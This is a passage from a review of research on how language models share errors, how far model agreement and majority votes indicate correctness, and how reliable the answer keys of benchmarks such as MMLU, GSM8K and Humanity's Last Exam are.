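Kohli found a similarly small family effect in a panel of nine models that included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 items, and Kohli counted their most common label as correct. Error correlation was about 0.44 between models in the same family and 0.39 between models in different families. In each of the three most correlated pairs, the two models came from different companies. Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation, at 0.60. A panel of only the most accurate model from each of the seven families had 1.93 effective votes, fewer than the full panel's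 2.18.

These figures come from the effective-votes formula given earlier, which the statistician Leslie Kish published in 1965. To check them without assuming equal correlations, Kohli divided the number of models by the largest eigenvalue of their correlation matrix and got 2.16 for the full panel.

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item. The majority answer was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. On two similar datasets, the best model beat the majority answer by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

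Chen compared 15 current models and found correlations of 0.53 within families and 0.46 across them on a mixture of easier tests. On MMLU-Pro, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.38. A model from another developer is therefore only a slightly more independent checker than one from the same family.

### Finding false claims that two models accept

Disagreement between models cannot reveal a false claim that both accept, so Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to find such claims from the models' internal activity. When they trained and tested it on the same dataset, using mass-mean probes, it ranked a shared error as more suspicious than a true claim 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Between 31% and 48% of the tenth of claims it ranked most suspicious were false, compared with 5% to 18% of all claims that both models accepted.

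The detector's success rate fell to between 64% and 66% on datasets it wasn't trained on. It did worse than guessing in 67 of 428 tests with mass-mean probes. On the common misconceptions, 40% of the claims it flagged were false, only slightly more than the 36% expected from a random selection.

The detector did as well with the internal activity of one model as with both. Ranking the claims with logistic probes trained only to tell truth from falsehood gave better results, succeeding 90% of the time. A score based on how close each claim was to a logistic probe's dividing line reached 77% and needed no labels beyond those used to train the probe. A tester without labelled examples from the right subject may therefore do better with a model's own uncertainty than with a detector trained on something else.

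### Four models on the world's writing systems

Few of these experiments tested specialist facts like those in an encyclopedia. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (Fukui, 2026) did, using ten yes-or-no questions about each of 300 writing systems, such as whether the Adlam script, used by many Fulani speakers in West Africa, runs from right to left. Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o, Grok-3-mini and DeepSeek-V3 each answered all 3,000 questions. All four gave the same wrong answer to 172 of them, or 5.7%.

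Independent errors are unlikely to explain how many questions all four models got wrong. If the models were equally accurate and every question were equally hard, each model would have to be wrong on 49% of the questions to produce that many unanimous errors. If each were wrong on 20%, all four would be wrong on about five questions.

The models credited scripts with features they lacked 3.9 times as often as they missed features the scripts had. One feature, "used for religion", accounted for 43.6% of the unanimous errors, and without it the ratio fell to 1.8. Fukui attributes this imbalance to the text that all four models learned from. However, the reference answers come from Fukui's own database, and whether a script counts as religious depends partly on the definition. Some of the 172 unanimous answers counted as errors may therefore reflect a different reading of the question, though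 a user comparing the four models would have had no warning in either case.

### What causes the shared errors

Several causes could produce the same overlap, and each needs a different test.

| Possible cause | Test that can isolate it |
|---|---|
| Faulty or ambiguous questions | Have experts check the key, then measure again without the faulty items |
| Preference for an option's position | Move the options around, or ask without options |
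| Common misconceptions | Compare the models' wrong answers with those that people give |
| Similar post-training | Compare versions of the same models before and after post-training |
| Shared training text | Train otherwise identical models on different text |

Faulty questions can explain some cases where nearly all models agree on a "wrong" answer. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, examined 37 models' answers to MMLU-Pro. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models chose the same option, which was marked wrong. Six of those seven had a wrong answer key or more than one right option, so most of the models may well have been right. The seven were among 160 questions that all 37 models missed, and on most of those the wrong answers were more varied.

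Errors in a test's answer key could also help explain why accurate models seem to share more mistakes. Suppose a four-option test has 50 wrong entries in its key, and two models give the true answer to all 50. On other questions that both miss, they choose the same wrong option a third of the time by chance. If the models are strong and both miss only 50 other questions, their answers match on 67% of the questions marked wrong for both. If they are weak and both miss 400 others, the figure is 41%. The strong models appear more alike only because the questions with wrong keys are a larger share of their apparent errors.

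Two results suggest that faulty answer keys are not the main cause of the overlap. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) had 15 open-weight models estimate quantities that people can only roughly guess. An audit flagged 5.5% of the reference answers as possibly wrong, but removing those questions changed the average shared error by only 5.3%. In Gorbett and colleagues' experiment, almost none of the simple factual statements were mislabeled, yet the models' errors on them still had a correlation of 0.28.

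Ambiguity in the items does not fully explain the correlation between models either. Kohli estimated how correlated people's answers would be by drawing ten labels per item from the pooled human answers, which simulates ten people who have nothing in common except the item. The ten simulated people had between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, corresponding to a correlation of roughly 0.08 to 0.16. The models' correlation on the same datasets was between 0.33 and 0.39.

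The order of the options can greatly affect a weak model's answers. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) gave 24 models the same 500 MMLU questions four times, with the options in a different order each time. Errors caused by a gap in knowledge should occur on the same questions regardless of the order, but those caused by a preference for a letter should depend on where the correct answer is placed. Apart from overall skill, the strongest pattern in which questions the models got right together followed the letter of the correct answer. This pattern depended largely on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, which answered "A" 81% of the time in the original order.

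When Ali counted an answer as right only if the model got it right in all four positions, little of the pattern remained, and most of what did came from two pairs of nearly identical models. A group of questions that models miss together may therefore not reveal a shared gap in their knowledge. Ali's result is compatible with those of Kim and colleagues, because Ali's analysis set aside each question's general difficulty and ignored which wrong answer a model chose.

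Position preferences explain much less of the overlap among stronger models. When Kohli reversed the order of the labels in the instructions, the number of effective votes barely changed, from 2.18 to 2.15. The models in Fortuna and Bertalanič's experiment had no options to choose from, yet their errors on the same questions had correlations of 0.60 to 0.69. The researchers calculated these correlations after removing the models' shared tendency to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones.

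Reordering the options does not remove a model's preference for their content. Bradley gave GPT-4o lists of answers without any question, 1,200 times each, and the model still strongly favoured some answers. *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (Fei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates the effects of position and content statistically. Using 189 models and 31,554 questions, Fei, Zhang and colleagues estimated each model's ability and position preference, along with the characteristics of each option. Their method predicted unseen answers better than methods that record only whether an answer is right or wrong.

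Common misconceptions probably cause some shared errors, but not all of them. In Gorbett and colleagues' experiment, models' answers were in false agreement on 21.0% of the false claims in TruthfulQA, a test built around popular false beliefs. The rate was almost as high, 20.7%, on a test of whether one text follows from another. In Kohli's panel, half of the errors that all nine models made were reports of a contradiction where most of the people who labelled the sentences saw none.

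There is little evidence on how post-training affects shared mistakes. Goel and colleagues found that the link between capability and similar mistakes was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. They also studied models built on Mamba, an alternative to the usual transformer architecture, and concluded that a different architecture may not be enough to make errors more diverse.

Many researchers suspect that models make the same mistakes because they share training text, but they have not yet isolated its effect. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. It lists training text, post-training and architecture as possible causes but does not test them. Forecasting errors would be correlated even without these causes, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecast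 wrong in the same direction. All of these experiments used finished models, which differ in training text, architecture and post-training at the same time, so the results cannot show how much of the overlap in mistakes comes from the text.

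## Experiments on agreement and voting as signs of correctness

In experiments, answers that a model repeats or that a panel of models agrees on have been right anywhere from half the time to more than 99% of the time. Agreement is most reliable on problems that have many possible answers and that models usually solve. A majority vote can be much more accurate than the panel's average member, but it often does worse than the best member when the members differ widely in accuracy.

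### One model asked many times

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers collected by 53 people on a graduate computer science course. They asked a model from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family each question 50 times. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level, four-option science questions, and from AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

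Ding then checked whether answers with higher self-consistency were more likely to be right. The rank correlation between self-consistency and correctness, which is 0 if they are unrelated, ranged from 0.20 to 0.59 across twelve combinations of model, instructions and test. In all twelve, agreement was some evidence that an answer was right, but not strong evidence. On GPQA, even high agreement gave little assurance of a right answer.

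| Model, on GPQA | Most common answer right | Questions with at least 80% agreement | Most common answer wrong on those |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52% | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason step by step | 58% | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 77% | 48% |

GPT-4.1 was wrong on 52% of all the questions and on 48% of those where it mostly gave the same answer, so agreement among its answers was almost no evidence that they were correct. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was slightly more accurate and gave the same answer less often, and agreement among its answers was a better sign of correctness.

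Part of the agreement depended on the options' letters rather than their content. Ding put the options of 48 questions into two new random orders and ran the models again. GPT-4.1 mini's most common answer had the same content in every order on only 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1's on 56%. Both models chose option D about 15% of the time, although it should have been correct a quarter of the time. Testers who sample a multiple-choice question repeatedly should therefore change the order of the options between samples.

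A small check on three Claude models found similar results. Each model answered 48 of the GPQA questions ten times. Claude Opus 4.7 reached at least 80% agreement on 88% of the questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, 20% of the answers with that much agreement were wrong. The Claude models also shared some of GPT-4.1's errors. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1 both missed 15 questions and chose the same wrong option on ten of them. Sonnet chose the same wrong option as GPT-4.1 on ten of the 14 questions they both missed, and Opus did so on six of 12. Given how often each model picks each letter, chance would produce a match on 27% to 38% of such questions, so the overlap with Opus could be luck.

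These results have limits. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and, unlike most current models, does not reason at length before it answers. The Claude models do reason, but 48 questions are too few for precise estimates. Some GPQA entries also look ambiguous or wrong to Ding. On one question, the answer key lists B, but GPT-4.1 and all three Claude models answered D. If the models are right about such questions, the true error rate of GPT-4.1's confident answers is below 48%.

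Agreement was more useful for saving money. In Ding's simulation, a rule that stops sampling once a consensus forms needed 60% fewer samples and made no more errors.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, called a model's wrong answer a self-consistent error if 15 further samples all had the same meaning as that answer. They counted these errors on science and trivia questions in Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent ones stayed level or rose slightly, so asking again exposed a smaller share of the larger models' mistakes.

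Tan and colleagues then tested semantic entropy, a method that groups a model's samples by meaning and measures how scattered they are. Given one wrong and one right answer, the method gave the wrong one a higher uncertainty score between 82% and 92% of the time when the error was inconsistent, but only between 36% and 54% of the time when it was self-consistent. Guessing would give 50%. The drop follows almost from the definition, since identical samples have no scatter to measure. The more telling result is that classifiers trained on the model's internal activity also did worse on self-consistent errors. Detection improved in all 16 comparisons when the researchers added the internal activity of a second model processing the same answer.

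A second model helped because it rarely repeated the error. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Ding's overlap looks much larger, partly because it counts only questions that both models missed. If GPT-4.1 missed about half of the 46 questions in that comparison, as it did in the main test, the Claude models repeated between a quarter and two-fifths of its errors. That is still well above 9.6%, but with four options two models can also choose the same wrong answer by chance, which seldom happens with open answers.

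### Votes among unequal models

A majority vote of several models can be less accurate than the best of them alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, without a search tool, on 305 four-option questions that legal specialists had reviewed. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%, and a majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%.

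Manrique and colleagues attribute this to shared errors, because models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If the 87% is the share of failing models that picked the most popular wrong option, chance alone would make it high. That share is always 100% when only one model fails, and averages 67% when two models fail and pick at random among three wrong options.

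The models' unequal accuracy probably matters as much. Their scores ranged from 57.7% to 90.5% and averaged 74.6%. The vote scored almost ten points above that average and beat all but the top four of the 15 models.

A small calculation shows why weaker members can drag a vote down even if all errors are independent. Suppose a model with accuracy *a* votes on yes-or-no questions with two models of accuracy *b*. The vote differs from the best model's answer only when the other two both oppose it. They correct a mistake with probability (1 − *a*)*b*² and overrule a right answer with probability *a*(1 − *b*)². The vote therefore beats the best model only if

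*a* / (1 − *a*) < (*b* / (1 − *b*))².

When the two weaker models are each right 75% of the time, the vote helps only if the best model is right less than 90% of the time. If the weaker models' errors have a correlation of 0.4, that limit drops to about 82%.

Chen found the same problem in newer models. Across all 455 possible three-model panels from a pool of 15, the majority vote averaged 10 points below the panel's best member on MMLU-Pro and 2 points below it on a mixture of easier tests. Chen then took six models with accuracies between 74% and 86.5% and compared votes among three of them with votes among three samples from the best single model. The mixed panel scored 2.7 points higher on average. Its members' errors had a correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.80 for the repeated samples. On a set of mathematics problems the advantage was 2.0 points, which could be due to chance.

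### The most that any vote can achieve

Voting, like any method that chooses among models' answers, cannot get a question right if every model got it wrong. All 67 models missed 5.2% of Chen's 330 mathematics problems, so no such method could score above 94.8%. The best single model scored 83.6%, so these methods could improve on it by at most 11.2 points.

Getting near the ceiling is hard in practice. Chen trained a program to predict which of 15 models would answer each question correctly and send the question to that model. It captured about 9% of the possible gain, and the margin of error included zero. Three more elaborate versions did no better. One of them asked GPT-5 mini to choose the model, and GPT-5 mini chose the same one every time.

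The ceiling is also weak evidence of knowledge when a large panel takes a multiple-choice test. If 15 models guessed at random on four-option questions, at least one would be right on 98.7% of them. In the Colombian test, at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, which barely supports Manrique and colleagues' inference that the models collectively know the answers.

Of the five questions that every model missed, two had "both" or "none" as the right option, one depended on a government resolution that the models had not received, one was ambiguous, and one depended on a disputed legal doctrine. At least two of these failures suggest problems with the questions as much as with the models.

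Chen also proves that the correlation between pairs of models cannot determine how often a whole panel fails. Suppose three models, A, B and C, answer yes-or-no questions that fall into four equal groups.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel 1 | All wrong | Only A wrong | Only B wrong | Only C wrong | 75% |
| Panel 2 | All right | A and B wrong | A and C wrong | B and C wrong | 25% |

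In both panels, each model is wrong on half of the questions and each pair is wrong together on a quarter of them, so every error correlation is zero. Yet all the models are wrong together on 25% of the questions in the first panel and on none in the second, and the panels' majority votes have opposite results. To learn how a panel will perform, a tester has to test the whole panel on questions with known answers.

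### A panel that solves each problem from scratch

Liu reports better results from a different procedure. Qwen3-235B wrote 12 solutions to each problem. DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5 then each solved the problem once, without seeing those solutions or one another's work. The procedure selected the solution whose final answer matched the largest number of these three models' answers, and broke ties by how often each answer appeared among the 12 solutions.

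Liu compared this panel with four verifiers, which are models trained on graded solutions to score new ones. Three judge a solution step by step, and the fourth scores it as a whole. All the methods chose from the same 12 solutions.

| Test | Most common of the 12 answers | Best of four trained verifiers | Panel | Best possible choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (500 problems) | 95.2% | 95.6% | 96.6% | 98.6% |
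| AIME 2024 (30) | 36.7% | 56.7% | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| AIME 2025 (30) | 33.3% | 36.7% | 40.0% | 43.3% |
| GPQA (198) | 33.3% | 32.3% | 35.9% | 53.0% |

The panel matched or beat every trained verifier on every test, without needing any graded solutions. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, it beat the three step-by-step verifiers by more than chance would explain. Its lead over the fourth verifier could be due to chance, and so could its lead on GPQA over choosing the most common answer. The 20-point gain on AIME 2024 comes from six problems.

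Comparing independent solutions also worked better than reviewing them. When Qwen3-235B scored its own 12 solutions to each problem from 0 to 10, the top-scored solution was right less often than the most common answer on MATH-500, AIME 2024 and GPQA.

The GPQA scores are suspiciously low, since the best model in Chen's test got 84.6% on questions from the same set. Liu's examples of GPQA answers are written-out values such as "1900 kJ/mol", so strict matching may have rejected some correct answers. Liu checked the six GPQA questions on which all four models gave the same "wrong" answer. Two of those answers were right but in a different format. The other four came from habits the models share. In one, every model gave an energy per mole where the answer key gives it per gram.

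Liu tested whether variety itself helps by comparing panels of different models with repeated samples from the same models, keeping average accuracy equal. The mixed panels were 12.5 to 16.7 points more accurate on AIME 2024, but the difference was between −0.8 and 3.6 points on AIME 2025 and GPQA. Using different models can therefore improve accuracy much more than taking extra samples, but it doesn't always help.

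Liu's forecasting formula, described earlier, helps tell these cases apart in advance. It predicts a panel's accuracy and what Liu calls the shared-error floor, the share of questions on which the whole panel gives the same wrong answer. It predicted a floor of 0.6% on MATH-500 (measured: 0.4%), 3.0% on GPQA (measured: 3.0%) and 15.5% on MMLU-Pro (measured: 14.3%). The formula was less accurate on the hardest problems. On AIME 2025, it predicted that a panel answering directly would be right 53% of the time, but the panel was right 43% of the time.

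### Learning which votes to trust

With enough questions whose answers are known, a program can learn how much weight to give each model. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) asked 15 models for the probability that statements about future events would come true. The main comparison used 94 statements whose outcomes became known only after every model's training had ended. Douven measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting true as 1 and false as 0. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% gives a score of 0.25.

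The plain average of the 15 forecasts scored 0.313 and their median scored 0.343, both worse than always forecasting 50%. Douven then trained two programs on 160 earlier statements. A small neural network scored 0.264. A logistic regression, which learns one weight per model, scored 0.241 and was the only one of the four methods to beat always forecasting 50%.

Douven credits the gain to models that make different errors. The regression gave larger weights to models whose errors were less correlated with the others' (a rank correlation of 0.48), and the weights were almost unrelated to individual accuracy. Caution probably also contributed. A formula that uses only the difference between Gemini Pro's and Claude Haiku 4.5's forecasts scored 0.243, and it can only produce probabilities between 27% and 73%. Pulling overconfident forecasts towards 50% would improve the score even if it added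 no knowledge. But caution can't explain the whole gain, because the regression also ranked a true statement above a false one 63% of the time, while the plain average did so only half the time.

The study also shows that testing a panel on old questions can overstate its judgement, because its members may have read the answers in training. On the original 208 statements, many of which concerned events from before the models' training ended, the average forecast of five small models had a Brier score 36% higher (worse) than that of ten larger ones. On the 94 later statements, the gap was 9%.

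In *Learning to Trust the Crowd*, Kallem (2026) trained a similar program to combine the answers of three small models, using questions with known answers in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. The program was 4.6 points more accurate than the best of the three models and 8.1 points more accurate than a majority vote, so the vote was 3.5 points less accurate than the best model. These figures may be unreliable, because Kallem describes a sample of 1,000 questions from TruthfulQA, which contains only 817.

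### Whether disagreement is the stronger signal

Disagreement between models may be a useful warning even if agreement is often unreliable. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), which describes a system for testing models on specific applications, calls agreement weak evidence of correctness and disagreement strong evidence that something should be checked. The system's developers found their first wrongly accepted translation when a second model, which they were trying because of its cost, disagreed with the original model.

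Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, tested a cheap way to measure disagreement. One model answers a question, and a second model reads the answer without writing its own. The second model gives each token (a word or part of a word) a probability, and the score is

exp(−average of log *p*),

where *p* is that probability and the average runs over the answer's tokens. If the second model gives every token a probability of one half, the score is 2. At 1% each, it is 100. A high score means that the answer surprised the second model.

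On MMLU, this score rated a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one 73% of the time on average, compared with 60% for the first model's own uncertainty. On trivia questions without a supporting text, the model's own uncertainty did slightly better (78% against 75%).

Having the second model answer the question itself takes more computation but usually works better. Gorbett and Jana compared the methods on pairs of models whose accuracy differed by more than five points.

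| Method | MMLU | Trivia, no supporting text | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second model's surprise at the answer | 75% | 76% | 62% |
| Comparison with the second model's own answer | 76% | 79% | 90% |
| Asking the second model if the answer is true | 52% | 53% | 60% |

Asking a model directly whether an answer was true worked barely better than guessing. This matches Liu's finding that models check better by solving a problem than by judging a solution. Disagreement also failed to reveal errors when the two models had the same gaps in knowledge. When Qwen2.5-7B checked Mistral-7B on trivia with a supporting text, the surprise score did worse than guessing, at 42%. All the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the checker was always at least as accurate as the model it checked. The results therefore don't show how well weaker models can check the strongest one, as they would have to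 if a tester had the best available model write the answer key.

Liu's results separate questions on which four models all agreed from those on which they split, which allows a direct test of the claimed asymmetry. The last two columns of this table are calculated from the published figures. When the models split, the panel's answer is the most common one.

| Test | Panel unanimous | Right when unanimous | Wrong when split | Share of wrong answers that a split exposes |
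|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94% | 98.5% | 20% | about half |
| MATH-500 | 85% | 99.5% | 27% | 91% |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | 53% | 92.5% | 48% | 85% |
| MMLU-Pro | 48% | 70% | 77% | 74% |
| GPQA | 13% | 77% | 69% | 95% |

The asymmetry holds on GSM8K, where a split multiplies the odds of a wrong answer by about nine, while unanimity less than doubles the odds of a right one. It reverses on GPQA, where unanimity multiplies the odds of a right answer by almost six and a split multiplies the odds of a wrong one by only 1.3. On MMLU-Pro, both factors are 2.8. Agreement and disagreement are thus each especially informative when they are rare.

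The models unanimously gave an answer marked wrong on about 1.4% of GSM8K questions, but roughly 5% of that test is invalid, so in some of these cases the models may be right and the answer key wrong. Unanimity would then be better evidence of correctness than this comparison suggests.

The value of agreement also varied widely in the true-or-false experiment by Gorbett and colleagues. On three of their datasets, when both models in a typical pair accepted a claim, the odds that it was true rose by a factor of between 1.7 and 11.5.

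It still makes practical sense to treat disagreement and unanimity differently. Disagreement sends the question to a person, who can take some time to confirm a right answer, but unanimity usually ends the check, so nobody corrects the panel if it is wrong. On 164 programming problems, Liu's four models wrote programs that behaved identically in 147 cases, and 95% of those passed the tests. When the programs differed, the panel's choice passed 53% of the time. Unanimous cases were so common that they still included seven of the panel's 15 failures.

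### Answer format, difficulty and the choice of members

The number of possible answers affects how well self-consistency indicates correctness, apart from how hard the questions are. GPT-4.1 mini got fewer AIME problems right than GPQA questions, yet its self-consistency was a better guide to correctness on AIME, with rank correlations of 0.52 to 0.59 compared with 0.26 to 0.38. Repeated guesses are less likely to match when there are a thousand possible answers, as on AIME, than when there are four, as on GPQA.

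Removing the options from a multiple-choice test makes models less likely to agree by chance, so agreement is stronger evidence that an answer is correct. It also makes the questions harder, so models have fewer correct answers to agree on. When Chen did this with GPQA, average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%, and the best model's from 91% to 77%.

On tests with open answers, difficulty clearly affects how often unanimous panels are wrong. When Liu's panels were unanimous, they were wrong on 0.5% of MATH-500 answers and 7.5% of OlympiadBench answers. They were never wrong on AIME, but they were unanimous on only 16 of its 60 problems, too few to rule out an error rate of 15%.

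A tester who wants the most accurate answers would do best to choose strong panel members of similar accuracy, or to use the best model alone if its lead is large. On the programming problems, the members' accuracy ranged from 81% to 93.3%, and their consensus scored 90.9%, below the best member. But the best model for a new subject may be unknown, and a tester cannot tell from a single answer by that model which questions need review. A panel can be worth using to find those questions even when its vote is less accurate.

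Keeping only the questions on which a panel is unanimous also changes the test. It would discard 15% of MATH-500 and 47% of OlympiadBench, mostly the harder problems, which best separate strong models. On GPQA it would discard 87%, and by Liu's grading 23% of the remaining answers would still be wrong.

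## Audits of published answer keys

The experiments above scored models against answer keys that people wrote, which can contain mistakes. Auditors found faults in roughly 6% of MMLU and 9% of GSM8K, two of the most widely used tests. For Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder collection, estimates range from 15% to 29%. Its organisers kept questions that models got wrong, which probably contributed to the higher rate because models nearly always appear to get a question wrong when its key is mistaken.

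### MMLU and GSM8K

MMLU dates from 2020, and students gathered many of its questions from free practice exams online. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2025) rechecked 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects for *Are We Done with MMLU?* and published the result as MMLU-Redux. They estimate that 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain an error. Error rates varied widely by subject, and in virology 57% of the questions they checked had an error. Some questions or options were unclear. In other cases, the key marked the wrong option, no option was right, or more than one was.

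GSM8K has 1,319 test problems in school mathematics. In 2025, Vendrow and colleagues ran several leading models on them and reread the 219 problems on which at least one model's answer differed from the key. They found 99 of these sound, removed 110, mostly for ambiguous wording, and corrected the answers to 10. The 120 faulty problems make up 9% of the test, while Truong and colleagues put the figure at about 5%. Vendrow and colleagues did not reread the other 1,100 problems, so a wrong answer in the key that every model also gave would have gone undetected.

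### How Humanity's Last Exam chose its questions

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data company, organised Humanity's Last Exam. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes their method. Nearly 1,000 specialists from 50 countries contributed questions. The 50 best earned $5,000 each and the next 500 earned $500 each, and anyone with an accepted question could become a co-author.

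Before submitting a question, contributors had to test it on models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. A question with a short written answer qualified only if every model got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question only if all but one did. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, of which about 13,000 qualified. Reviewers with graduate degrees then helped refine the questions, and organisers and expert reviewers approved the final selection. The public exam has 2,500 questions, and the organisers hold others back to detect models that have trained on the public ones.

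The reviewers mostly checked whether a question followed the guidelines. The organisers did not expect them to verify the whole solution, because many submissions were highly specialised. The difficulty test could not make up for this, since a contributor with a wrong answer would pass it easily.

The organisers audited the exam before release. They recruited students from leading US universities to solve 200 of the questions in full, removed or revised questions with faults like those the students found, and repeated the exercise on another 200. After the second round, they estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public set. With a sample of 200, the margin of error is about five percentage points either way. The organisers consider this rate in line with other well-known benchmarks, though it is more than twice the rate for MMLU. They also invited the public to report errors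 after release and checked each report by hand.

### FutureHouse's audit and the organisers' reply

In July 2025, FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI tools for science, published an audit of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam. The audit covered all 321 text-only questions in those subjects, according to *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025). FutureHouse checked the answers with the help of independent experts and Crow, a model-based agent that searches scientific papers. Peer-reviewed research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation.

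The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong or misleading* gives the more exact figure of 29%, or about 93 questions, and reports that FutureHouse released a smaller, vetted set in response. The audit covered every text question in chemistry and biology, so it has no sampling error, but its result may not hold for the rest of the exam. Mathematics makes up 41% of the questions, and mathematical answers can often be proved without consulting the literature.

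The organisers report a lower rate from a peer review of biology, chemistry and health questions. Experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers, or 25% if a single dissenting reviewer counted as disagreement. In several cases, one reviewer knew of something the others had missed, such as a decades-old paper, that confirmed the key's answer. The organisers therefore argue that an audit needs several reviewers and a reply from the question's author.

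They also object that some questions draw on the contributors' own experiments, which a literature search may not confirm. They add that some multiple-choice questions ask for the most plausible option, while outside reviewers looked for evidence supporting the answer by itself.

The second objection is reasonable, because an answer can be the best of five options without being a good general statement. But accepting the first means that outsiders cannot tell a right entry from a wrong one when only a contributor's unpublished experiments support the answer. Even at 18%, more than one answer in six is still in dispute.

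### How the rule for counting changes the error rate

The gap between 18% and 25% came only from the number of objections required. To see how large this effect can be, suppose an exam has 1,000 questions, 100 of them faulty, and three reviewers independently check every question. Each reviewer notices 70% of the faults and wrongly objects to 5% of the sound questions.

| Objections needed | Faulty questions flagged | Sound questions flagged | Reported error rate |
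|---|---|---|---|
| One of three | 97 | 128 | 23% |
| Two of three | 78 | 7 | 8% |

The true rate is 10%. The first rule flags nearly all the faults but also many good questions, while the second misses about a fifth of the faults. A test-maker who can easily replace questions may prefer the first rule. Someone estimating how reliable the key is needs to know both of the reviewers' error rates, which audits seldom measure.

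### HLE-Verified

In February 2026, Zhai and colleagues published HLE-Verified, a revision of all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. In the first stage, outside experts judged each problem, answer and written solution separately, and several models attempted each question eight times. Internal experts weighed both kinds of evidence and accepted a question only if they found positive evidence that it was sound. They treated repeated failure by strong models as a reason to recheck a question, but did not treat agreement among models as proof that an answer was right.

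Questions that seemed repairable went to a second stage. Two expert teams independently proposed corrections, models suggested others, and the internal experts chose among these or combined them. They tried to change each question as little as possible and to keep what it was meant to test.

| Outcome | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted unchanged | 668 | 27% |
| Revised | 1,143 | 46% |
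| Undecided | 689 | 28% |

Many revisions corrected only notation or the written solution, which the scoring ignores, so the 73% figure doesn't mean that 73% of the exam's answers were wrong. The published scores give a better idea of how many revisions mattered. GPT-5.2 gained 9.95 percentage points on the whole text-only exam and 38.04 points on the questions whose problem or answer had changed. If its score on the other questions stayed the same, the changed questions made up 9.95/38.04, or 26%, of the total. The same calculation gives 26% for four of the other six models in the results table, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two.

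The gains of 7 to 10 points mentioned earlier are averages. The seven models with detailed results gained 7.8 to 11.5 points overall. Their ranking did not change, although DeepSeek-V3.2 narrowed its gap with Qwen3-Max-Thinking from 5.1 points to 1.8.

Wrong keys can also make a model look more overconfident than it is. Calibration error measures the gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28 after the revision.

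The answers that the experts faulted were usually wrong rather than vague or incomplete. Wrong answers made up about 70% of the answer faults in chemistry and 97% in biology and medicine. The key to one medical question gave the reticular formation as the site of the damage that caused a complete paralysis of the oculomotor nerve, which moves the eye. The revised answer is the midbrain, which contains the nerve's nucleus.

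Other corrections are more debatable. One question was about speculative decoding, in which one model drafts text and a second model accepts or rejects each piece. The answer had to give the share of the draft that the second model should accept if both are the same model. The original answer was less than 1, because graphics chips can produce slightly different numbers when drafting and when checking. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, which follows from the algorithm if the arithmetic is exact. An engineer could defend the original answer for real hardware, so the fault may lie in the question, which did not specify whether to assume exact arithmetic.

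The audit was also much less conclusive in some subjects. Among the questions that failed the first stage, the experts judged 37% of the mathematics answers wrong and were undecided about only a few. In physics, engineering and the humanities, they were undecided about roughly two-thirds to three-quarters. A subject can therefore have few proven errors either because its answer key is good or because its answers are hard to check.

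Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, so they had an interest in the results. Their published figures show no obvious bias towards Qwen. Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained 8.2 points, and four of the other six models gained more.

### The versions now in use

The organisers had planned for further corrections. In their *Nature* paper, they announced HLE-Rolling, a regularly updated version for researchers to adopt once models reach the original exam's noise ceiling. This ceiling is the highest score that errors in the key allow. If 15.4% of the entries are wrong and a perfect model never matches them, it is 84.6%.

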